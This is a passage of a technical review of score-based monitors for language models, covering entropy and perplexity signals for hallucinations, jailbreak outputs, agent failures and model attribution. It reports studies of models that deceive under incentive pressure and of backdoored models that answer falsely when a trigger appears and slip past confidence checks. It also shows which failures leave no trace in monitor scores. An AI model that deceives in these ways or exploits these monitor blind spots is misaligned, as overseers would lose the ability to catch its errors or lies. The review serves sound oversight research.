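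Both results are weaker than they sound. The test compares thousands of tokens, so it can detect tiny differences, and the median difference was small. At the entropy level where the two sets differed most, the shares of tokens below that level were 10 percentage points apart. Subtracting each set's average also makes a difference almost inevitable, because entropy can't fall below zero and many tokens are close to zero. If one set averages 0.3 nats and the other 0.4, the subtraction moves these near-certain tokens to about −0.3 in one set and −0.4 in the other, and the test detects that gap.

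Their detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), uses the tokens of faithful answers as a reference. Let F(h) be the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most h. An answer's score combines its average entropy with its highest:

CES = √( F(h_mean) × F(h_max) )

If 80% of reference tokens lie at or below the answer's average and 99% lie at or below the answer's maximum, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89. Higher scores suggest hallucination. A version without labels, which builds the reference from all the answers, performed equally well. The table gives the median AUROC over the 80 combinations.

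| Signal | What it needs | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | The number of tokens | 0.562 |
| Perplexity or average entropy | One answer with log-probabilities | 0.652 |
| CES | One answer with log-probabilities | 0.653 |
| Kernel language entropy, a softer form of semantic entropy | Several answers and a model that compares them | 0.647 to 0.651 |
| Regression on text embeddings | A numerical encoding of the text | 0.665 |

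CES beat perplexity by only 0.001, and that margin may be an artefact because Villani and colleagues built the reference from the same answers they scored. The two probably perform so similarly because of how CES is calculated. In a long answer, the highest entropy exceeds nearly all the reference values, so F(h_max) is close to 1 and CES ranks answers much as average entropy does.

An AUROC of 0.65 is low. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 23% of hallucinations. Of 1,000 answers with 270 hallucinations, it would catch about 63 and raise 73 false alarms. Performance varied a lot between datasets. For Llama-3-8B, CES had an AUROC of 0.79 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 0.57 on questions people had typed into Google.

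Villani and colleagues also prove that both error rates of their test shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof treats the tokens of all faithful answers as independent draws from one distribution, but real answers differ. Some correct answers have high entropy from start to finish, and the longer such an answer is, the more confidently the monitor flags it by mistake. The modest AUROCs suggest that these differences matter a good deal.

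Studies disagree about whether repeated sampling does better than scoring a single answer. In this comparison CES beat semantic entropy in 72% of the pairings. By contrast, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for the log-probability of the answer, using Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. On biomedical questions the figures were 0.74 and 0.66, and on a medical dataset where the model was right only 22% of the time, both were 0.69. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), using Llama-3.2-1B, mean token entropy scored 0.58, perplexity scored 0.63, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples, scored 0.80. The single-answer signals fall in the same weak range in all of these studies, while the benefit of drawing more samples depends on the model, the questions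 and the method.

Log-probabilities still detect hallucinations better than some other simple signals. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared them with counts of how often the words of a question or answer occur in the training data. With a 7B model, log-probabilities had the higher AUROC on all three datasets tested. The frequency of the question's words reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on open questions and had no measurable value when a supplied passage contained the answer.

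Some results on mathematics are much better, but they vary widely between models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro added up the token entropies of each solution to problems from MATH. This sum separated wrong from right solutions with an AUROC of 0.93 for Qwen3 4B, but only 0.60 for the larger Qwen3 8B. The sum also depends on length. For Llama-3.1 8B, the sum scored 0.89 and average entropy only 0.56, so most of the information seems to come from how long the solution was. Models often write more when they are stuck, and the experiment cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens, which would make some of the longest ones wrong automatically.

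### Refusals and harmful answers

Factual errors may show up as uncertainty in a model's token probabilities, but it is less obvious why harmful outputs would. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety training reinforces refusals until a few stock phrases take most of the probability, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around that training) leads the model to produce text it has been trained on less. The paper measured the average token entropy of responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts.

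| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.476 |

If refusals count as the acceptable outputs, the statistic in the last column is the largest gap between power and false-alarm rate that any threshold can achieve. For Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of 0.57 could mean flagging 75% of the harmful answers and 18% of the refusals. Drawing straight lines from that threshold's point on the ROC curve to the curve's two ends gives an approximate AUROC of (1 + 0.569)/2, or 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B, the lowest of the four models.

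These figures don't show that entropy can find harmful outputs in ordinary traffic, because the comparison leaves out ordinary helpful answers. Refusals are short and formulaic, so almost any informative answer, harmful or not, might have higher entropy than a refusal. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They sorted tokens by function and found the lowest entropy in words such as "I cannot" and "illegal". The highest was in words that signal willingness to help, such as "Sure", "Here" and "steps", which also appear in harmless answers such as recipes.

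Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful, 490 are refusals and 9,500 are ordinary answers. If ordinary answers had the same entropies as harmful ones, the monitor above would catch seven or eight harmful outputs but also flag 88 refusals and 7,125 ordinary answers. Real ordinary answers would vary in entropy, with short factual replies lower and poems higher, and the monitor would be useful only if harmful outputs stood out from that whole range.

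Entropy is better suited to the narrower task of detecting refusals when a prompt is already known to be harmful, since low entropy then suggests that the model refused. But someone or something must first read the prompt, and a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" can identify many refusals without log-probabilities. Shen and colleagues use such a search as one of their measures of refusal. Each model would also need its own entropy threshold. The midpoint between the two averages for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.82, which is below the average for refusals from Qwen2.5-3B.

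*TERM* (2026), which describes a jailbreak defence, looks at both harmless and harmful prompts. Its signal is attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text and requires access to the model's internals. On three open models, the signal fluctuated for both kinds of prompt, and *TERM* cautions against using it to label individual outputs as harmful.

Earlier filters, now mainly of historical interest, applied perplexity to the prompt instead of the output. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tried to detect attacks in which an algorithm appends a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under the small model GPT-2, but some ordinary prompts with code, mathematics or foreign words scored even higher. A classifier that also used prompt length caught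 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people, which were fluent and had normal perplexity. Later work still looks for attacks in the prompt but uses richer statistics, such as how entropy rises and falls from token to token (*What Intermediate Layers Know*, 2026).

### Agents that fail partway through a task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a search engine. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested signals on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They ran five open models, from 27 billion to one trillion parameters, on three benchmarks, and asked each agent to state its confidence at every step. The table covers the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and uses signals from completed runs.

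| Signal | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the last step | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Highest token entropy in the run | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Stated confidence at the last step | about 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.92 |

For each signal, Li and colleagues report results using the method of summarising a run that most often performed best in these same tests, which slightly inflates the results. Perplexity was weakest on the largest model, Kimi K2.6, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58, while stated confidence worked far better.

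Stated confidence is a weak signal until the run is over. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once, and runs averaged 8.5 such changes. Low confidence at step 10 may therefore concern an idea that the agent drops at step 12. A monitor can use the final confidence to decide whether to run the task again, but by then the agent has taken all its actions.

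In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. This less favorable result is compatible with the 0.85 above, because they checked whether confidence matched the success rate at several points in a run, while the 0.85 measures ranking at the end. They also found that pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in runs.

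The probability of a run's text can even be lower for successful runs than for failed ones. On simulated customer-service tasks, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs for this probability of 0.21 for an airline and 0.30 for a shop, against 0.49 and 0.52 for stated confidence. The figures are noisy, since a random score had 0.44 and 0.47 instead of the expected 0.5. Length may explain the reversal. The probability of a text falls with every token, so successful runs would tend to have lower probabilities if they were longer. Reversing the score would give 0.79 and 0.70, but an operator would need labelled runs to know to reverse it.

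Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitored agents through their telemetry, the data that software records at each step. The study covers 2,823 runs, with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its basic form, the telemetry describes each step with 43 numbers:

- 32 come from the text of the step, through a hash that counts three-character sequences and folds the counts into a short list.
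- 4 summarise the surprisal of the tokens.
- 7 describe the action, such as the type of tool call, the time it took, the length of the output and whether an error occurred.

The monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step's numbers. It totals its prediction errors separately for each of the three kinds of data and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a threshold. The hash preserves traces of the wording, so the monitor is not fully content-blind. Dubey tested how much surprisal contributes by removing the surprisal numbers, which changed the AUROC by 0.000 on the four datasets that included them. Surprisal might still rank runs better than chance by itself, but it added nothing to the text and action data.

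Detection improved when Dubey added nine features computed from the text of tool results, such as whether a result was valid JSON (a standard data format) and whether it shared words with the query. The monitor then caught 58% of runs with corrupted content, up from 27%, and 79% of runs with behavioural failures, such as repeating the same call, up from 74%.

The AUROC of the main monitor depended heavily on where it had learned what a successful run looks like.

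| Runs | Main monitor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, calibrated on its own runs | 0.885 | 0.527 when calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B |
| Short research tasks, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.777 | 0.848 for a simpler monitor without memory |
| Short research tasks, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.556 | 0.665 for the simpler monitor |
| ATBench, an outside set of safe and unsafe runs | 0.779 | 0.457 for the simpler monitor |

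On AFTraj-2K, another outside dataset, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. But with false alarms limited to 5%, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random flagging would. Most failures there ended within three steps of starting, which left little time for errors to add up. On ATBench, the monitor detected 31% of unsafe runs overall, 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges, and 4% of those with inaccurate information.

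Most of the failures in Dubey's own data were produced by injecting a fault into a run. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed, and the monitors distinguished these from the successful runs no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.42. In seven of the 11, the agent stopped without answering, and a rule that checked whether the final step was empty or contained only a tool call caught all seven.

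Where the task allowed it, a narrow check of the content did better than the statistical monitor. For tasks that required adding up figures from tool results, Dubey wrote a program that recomputed the total. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. A general-purpose judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did less well, catching 55% of failures in a labelled sample at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It found every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted context, a type of failure that the monitor always caught on the same dataset.

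### Estimating the quality of a group

An operator may want to know which kinds of request a model handles badly, without needing a verdict on each response. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's Entropy Sentinel estimates the average quality of a group of responses. It computes an entropy at each position from the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, and summarises each response in 17 numbers.

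Eleven of these numbers describe the entropies: their mean, standard deviation, maximum and sum, five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, and two measures of the distribution's shape. The other six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. These six overlap a good deal, because three, including perplexity, are rescaled versions of average surprisal and two are versions of the highest surprisal.

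A small classifier turns these numbers into an estimated probability that the response is correct. In the main tests it was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and it used only ten of the entropy statistics. The operator trains it on responses with known labels. For a new group of n responses, the estimated accuracy is the average prediction:

Â = (1/n) Σ_i P̂(x_i)

where P̂(x_i) is the classifier's prediction for response i.

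Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested the system on ten benchmarks in mathematics and science with nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a separate classifier for each model on two benchmarks and estimated the model's accuracy on the other eight. When the training pair combined easy school problems (GSM8K) with very hard ones (OlympiadBench), the average error ranged from 0.03 for Phi-3.5-mini to 0.15 for GPT-OSS 20B. An error of 0.15 means, for example, estimating an accuracy of 60% as 45% or 75%. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the average error rose to between 0.09 and 0.19.

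The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of classifier. Across all the models and settings, training on the best pair of benchmarks gave a median error of 0.087, and training on the worst pair gave 0.259. The worst pair contained only hard problems, so the classifier had few correct answers to learn from and gave poor estimates on easier benchmarks. A much simpler method, which sets a threshold on one statistic and estimates accuracy as the share of responses that pass the threshold, was also competitive. When the statistic was the highest entropy, the median error over all training sets was 0.08, against 0.13 for the random forest. However, the classifier can also learn from graded scores, which a simple count can't represent.

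Benchmarks are easier to tell apart than most groups in real traffic because accuracy differs more between them. The nine models averaged 26% on OlympiadBench and 11% on LiveMathBench, while a deployed model's accuracy might fall from 80% to 75%, a change smaller than many of the errors above. The operator could still detect this drop if the error for a given group stays constant, but the experiment did not test that, since it compared different benchmarks and did not follow one group over time.

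Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran a more realistic test on WildBench, a set of challenging prompts from real users in 11 categories. GPT-5.4-Mini rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the classifier on ten categories and predicted the average rating of the eleventh, repeating this with each category held out in turn. The table shows the correlation r between predicted and actual category averages, both for this classifier and for the same procedure using only response length.

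| Model | r with entropy | 95% interval | r with length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 | −0.14 |
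| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 | 0.11 |

The estimates correlated with the judge's assessments for four models. For the other five, the intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no relationship. Even the correlations for the first four are imprecise, because there are only 11 categories. Length explains little of these correlations, except perhaps for Llama, and adding it to the entropy statistics barely changed the results.

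An operator could not have predicted from the first test which models would do well in the second. Ministral 3 3B had a correlation of 0.98 on the benchmarks when trained on the easy and hard pair, but −0.22 in the second test. The useful statistics also changed. The sum of entropies was among the best signals in mathematics, but for Phi-3.5-mini its correlation with the category ratings was only 0.14. An operator would therefore have to check the system against rated responses from the model and traffic being monitored. The classifier also learns to predict the judge's ratings, so if it does this well, it inherits the judge's biases.

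Scores can estimate the accuracy of a group of responses well even when they barely separate the correct responses from the wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gives 500 of 1,000 responses a score of 0.7 and the other 500 a score of 0.6, and that 70% of the first half and 60% of the second are in fact correct. Then 350 responses in the higher-scoring half and 300 in the lower are correct, so the true accuracy is 650/1,000, which equals the average score of 0.65. But the classifier is poor at detecting individual errors. Flagging the lower-scoring half would catch 200 of the 350 wrong responses (57%) and also flag 300 of the 650 correct ones (46%). The AUROC is about 0.55.

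Now suppose a harder group arrives, in which 900 responses score 0.6 and 100 score 0.7. The average score falls to 0.61, and if the scores still match reality, about 61% of the responses are correct. The operator learns that this group is worse, but still can't tell which responses are wrong. Averaging works because the uncertainty about individual responses largely cancels in a large group, but it doesn't remove an error that all the scores share. If the classifier scores every answer to a legal question 0.1 too high, the average for those answers will also be 0.1 too high.

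The benchmark results also show only a weak link between how well the classifier ranks single responses and how accurate the group estimates are. Across pairs of models and benchmarks, the AUROC for single responses explained less than 10% of the variation in the error of the group estimates. Some estimates were accurate even where the classifier ranked single responses at close to chance.

For an operator with a few hours of reviewers' time, a falling estimate for one category is a reason to read that category's responses first. The estimate does not protect against a single dangerous output. If one response in 1,000 contains instructions for a weapon and its score drops from 0.95 to 0, the group average falls by less than 0.001. Chance alone moves the average by about 0.003 if individual scores typically vary by 0.1. The average is also available only after users have received their responses.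 Applying a threshold to each response's score would not solve the problem, because scores are weak at detecting single bad outputs. The classifier also learned to predict correctness or a judge's approval, so it could give accurate weapon instructions a high score.

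## Which failures leave no trace in the score?

Some bad outputs have the same scores as good ones, so no threshold, classifier or amount of calibration data can tell them apart using the scores alone.

### A limit on every rule that sees only a score

Let P_good be the distribution of the score on acceptable outputs and P_bad its distribution on bad ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in probability that any set A of scores can show:

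TV = max_A [ P_bad(A) − P_good(A) ]

If the score takes finitely many values, the distance equals half the sum of |P_bad(s) − P_good(s)| over all values s. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no score occurs in both groups.

Any fixed rule that sees only the score amounts to a set A of scores that trigger an alarm. Its power is P_bad(A) and its false-alarm rate is P_good(A), so

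power − false-alarm rate = P_bad(A) − P_good(A) ≤ TV

because TV is the largest value this difference can take. Flipping coins doesn't help, since a randomised rule is an average of fixed rules and can't beat the best of them. If the distributions coincide, P_bad(A) equals P_good(A) for every set A, and power equals the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 60% of good outputs score low, 30% medium and 10% high, while 30% of bad outputs score low, 30% medium and 40% high. The distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. Flagging the high scores reaches the limit, because the power is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the earlier sections is also the largest such gap, but only among rules with a single threshold. The full distance can be larger, for instance when bad outputs have either very low or very high entropy, because a rule can flag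 both ends. For a monitor that uses several numbers, the limit applies to their joint distribution.

It is easy to construct a failure that leaves a model's scores unchanged. Suppose a model labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and a program swaps the two words before anyone sees the answer. The model's log-probabilities, and therefore its entropy and perplexity, stay the same, but every correct label is now wrong. A second model might give the swapped text unusual scores, since it would compute its own probabilities for the new words.

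### Log-probability plus entropy averages zero

One natural way to watch a model as it writes is to compare each token's log-probability with the value to expect from the model's own distribution. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, show why this comparison can't detect errors. If the system draws token w_t from the distribution p, and H_t is the entropy of p, then, given the text so far,

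E[ log p(w_t) + H_t ] = Σ_v p(v) log p(v) + H_t = −H_t + H_t = 0

The derivation doesn't depend on whether the token is right or wrong. The running sum of these terms is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

The identity requires the entropy to come from the distribution the system actually samples from. If the system applies a temperature or drops unlikely tokens before sampling, the entropy must reflect those changes. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a system that always picks the top token would get −0.357 + 0.802 = +0.445 at every step, even though nothing is wrong.

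A model can fail obviously by repeating one sentence for 200 tokens and still move this monitor's running sum less than one mildly unusual word does. Suppose the model gives the next word of the loop a probability of 0.999 at each step and a single alternative 0.001. The loop word has a log-probability of −0.0010 and the entropy is 0.0079 nats, so the term, which is their sum, is +0.0069. The alternative would give −6.90, so the probability-weighted average is zero. The model has an 82% chance of staying in the loop for 200 tokens, in which case the running sum reaches only about 1.4. One harmless word with a probability of 0.1, drawn from the three-token distribution above, moves the sum by 1.5.

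Ettifouri and colleagues tested the monitor on artificial token streams, 100 for each of four kinds of behaviour. It raised an alarm when the running sum left an Azuma–Hoeffding band, a range that a martingale with bounded steps rarely leaves. It flagged 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops. Such a band limits false alarms for a single check at a fixed length, but this monitor checked repeatedly, which probably explains some of the false alarms on healthy streams.

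Ettifouri and colleagues' replacement scores each token from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.7 on verbatim repetition of recent text and 0.3 on sudden rises in entropy. It adds up the excess over a baseline and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. On the artificial streams, it caught every loop and raised no alarms on healthy text, which is unsurprising because they built the streams to illustrate the mechanism. The monitor is not strictly content-blind, because its repetition measure compares the words themselves.

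They then ran a pilot on 100 GSM8K problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. At first the monitor raised alarms on 93% to 95% of the solutions. The detailed results show that these alarms came from the replacement score, although the paper's introduction attributes them to token log-probability. The replacement score's baseline was 0.15, while healthy solutions averaged 0.23, so the total climbed on almost every solution.

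Raising the baseline to 0.41 made the alarms more selective. At 4-bit and 16-bit precision, 61% and 57% of them were correct, against 38% for flagging at random. Power was 46% and 56%, respectively, and the false-alarm rate was about 20%, four times the nominal 5%. Even these figures may overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers did not strictly separate the calibration data from the test data.

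Loops were also rare. The common failure was that the model never finished. 49% of the wrong 4-bit solutions hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 6% of the right ones. Flagging every solution that hit the limit would have caught slightly more errors than the calibrated monitor, with less than a third as many false alarms. That rule needs only a token count, but it can't flag a solution until the model has used all 2,048 tokens.

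### Testing whether a model produced a text

The zero average holds only for text sampled from the model, so it is useful for checking where a text came from. Dividing the running sum by the number of tokens gives the average entropy minus the average surprisal (log-perplexity). Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that these two averages converge as a sampled text gets longer.

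The deviation at each step averages zero regardless of the earlier steps, so deviations at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If no step has a variance above V, the mean deviation over N tokens has a variance of at most V/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the size of the mean deviation exceeds a tolerance ε with probability at most V/(Nε²). With V = 4 and 1,000 tokens, the probability that it exceeds 0.2 nats is at most 10%.

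The proof by Mudireddy and colleagues assumes that every non-zero token probability lies above some fixed floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰. It doesn't require tokens to be independent or the model's behaviour to stay constant through the text. The convergence is in probability, meaning the chance of a gap larger than any given tolerance approaches zero as the text gets longer, but a particular finite text can still deviate. They did not prove the converse, and a text from elsewhere might match by coincidence.

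In their experiments, texts from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B had a log-perplexity within two standard deviations of the predicted value under the model that produced them. This was true even of very long outputs that became repetitive and ungrammatical, so a match is not evidence of quality. Under Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT were both several standard deviations above the predicted value. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were below it, because Llama had memorised them and gave their exact words more probability than randomly sampled text usually gets.

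*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) adds a bound for finite texts, showing that the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with length. The bound's constants are loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of half a nat, the text must be well over 100,000 tokens long for the bound to guarantee a probability below 5%.

The test worked much better in practice. Radvand and colleagues compared human passages with 300-token passages in which a model continued 30 human-written tokens. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly attributed at most 1% of human passages to the model. On Wikipedia text, the test identified 96% of the passages from Llama 3 8B and 72% of those from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Log-probability without the comparison to entropy identified 1% of each.

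To rule out other sources, the theory must also assume that the score of their text differs from the model's entropy by at least a fixed margin. Radvand and colleagues point out that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no test can tell identical distributions apart. An operator could use the test to notice that someone has replaced an approved model, but it wouldn't flag a dangerous answer from the approved model itself.

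### Errors that come with high confidence

A model can repeat the same mistake across samples, which keeps semantic entropy low. In an example from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), a model answered "What is a third divided by a half?" with 6 because it read "a third" as the number 3. The other samples repeated the mistake, so the semantic entropy was 0. Invented citations can also have low entropy.

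Such cases are common even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions the models could answer correctly, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already described such errors with both high answer probability and low semantic entropy.

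Sometimes the distribution does contain a hint. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the step where the model settles on an answer, in nine Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinated outputs, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2. But the researchers knew which concept was correct. The spread of probabilities alone doesn't show whether the alternative to the chosen answer is the correct answer or just another spelling of the chosen one, such as "St" for "Saint".

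Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeats from errors that vary. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets, SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
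|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition. All the samples agree on them, so their entropy is at its minimum and can't be higher than a right answer's. The result for answer probability is more informative, because the selection did not force its performance to drop as far as it did.

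The problem persists in larger models. On SciQ, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If the same happens in newer models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. A different model helps because it seldom makes the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, the second model has to process the answer, which takes more compute than reading off a number.

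Token entropy, already a weak sign of error, can become useless in very small models. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. The models usually replied with a single letter or word and gave it nearly all the probability.

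Repeated sampling still revealed disagreement. On one question, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D, which was wrong, with a reported token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The two numbers can't describe the same distribution. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of three or more other answers in five samples would be about one in 100 million. The prompts, answer lengths or sampling settings must have differed between the two measurements, so the experiment doesn't show that sampling can reveal uncertainty when the distribution has none. Each combination also had only 20 to 50 questions. For Gemma3-1B, repeated samples agreed on wrong answers, so semantic entropy was also near zero.

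### Errors that show in activations but not in confidence

In Tan and colleagues' table, the probes outperformed every output score on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a model's activations can contain evidence of an error that its output probabilities lack. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tried to measure how much of a probe's signal is separate from confidence.

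The probe read activations from the middle of a model and predicted which tokens of a Wikipedia text the model would predict badly. For the smallest GPT-2, the probe's score correlated at 0.55 with the model's loss, which is the surprisal of the actual next token. The correlation fell to 0.28 after Carmichael controlled for the highest token probability and the overall size of the activations, and to 0.20 after entropy was added as a control. A content-blind monitor could therefore have recovered much of what the probe found, but not all.

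The practical gain is less certain. Carmichael applied the probes to three larger models on reading comprehension, medical questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe and a confidence score each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the probe flagged errors that the confidence score missed, and these made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors.

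Random flagging would catch about as many of the errors that confidence misses as the probe does. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 40% of the medical questions wrong, so flagging 20% of the answers by confidence could catch at most half of the errors. A second monitor that flagged 20% at random would catch a further 10% of all errors if every answer flagged by confidence was wrong, and a further 16% if confidence did no better than chance. The probe caught a further 13.4%. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, Carmichael calculated that a random monitor would catch a further 13.0%, compared with 14.4% for the probe.

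The extra signal also depends on the model. After the controls for confidence and activation size, the correlation was 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B. In Pythia 1.4B, which was published with its training checkpoints, the correlation fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving.

Carmichael's probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 on wrong, highly confident answers to TruthfulQA. Tan and colleagues' probes did better on self-consistent errors, perhaps because they were trained on right and wrong answers to questions, while Carmichael's were trained on next-word prediction on Wikipedia. With access to activations, a monitor can look for such errors, but a probe still needs suitable training, and some models' activations may contain little evidence of the errors.

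### Deliberate, fluent and harmful answers

A model can give a harmful answer with high confidence. If many textbooks describe a dangerous procedure in the same standard way, the model can write it out with as little uncertainty as a recipe for bread.

Falsehoods can be just as predictable. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token in its examples. If the examples always give the same false answer to a question, training pushes the model toward a probability of 1 for that answer and an entropy of zero. Training can also make a model overconfident in general.

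Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested whether deception affects several kinds of confidence. They gave models scenarios that included pressures or incentives to mislead but didn't ask for false answers. GPT-5-Nano then read the models' reasoning and answers to decide which were deceptive. Each model also reported how likely its answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend it.

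When a model was asked how likely its answer was to be true, a low stated probability detected deceptive answers on two benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The average probability of the generated tokens was a weaker signal for both models. For GPT-OSS-20B, average token probability did better than stated probability on one benchmark, but that result is based on 33 deceptive answers. Self-reported confidence can therefore reveal some deception that token probabilities miss, if the operator asks how likely the answer is to be true and not how well the model could defend it.

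This stops working when a model has been trained to answer falsely. Asad and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to give false answers to yes-or-no questions whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, a version of Qwen2.5-72B rated its false answers 87% likely to be true on average. Stated probability of truth, willingness to defend the answer and token confidence all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. An AUROC near 0.5 means a simple threshold is almost useless, though the two distributions could still differ in spread.

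Internal measurements might find some lies that these scores miss. In *Rift* (2026), a model played a bluffing game in which it knew the answer and had to invent a false one. A measure called residual rank was higher for every lie than for the truthful answer to the same question, and the separation remained perfect when the prompt told the model to sound natural and avoid suspicion. The model was told to bluff only when it lied, so the measure may have picked up the instruction as well as the lie. A model that learned a falsehood in training gets no such instruction, so the result may not apply to it.

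## When does routing on a confidence score save money?

A score that misses confident errors may still be good enough to decide which model answers a routine query. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and the system passes the query to a larger model only if the small model's confidence score is low. The saving is easy to overestimate because the operator pays for the small model on every query, including those passed to the larger model.

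### Choosing a model before or after the first answer

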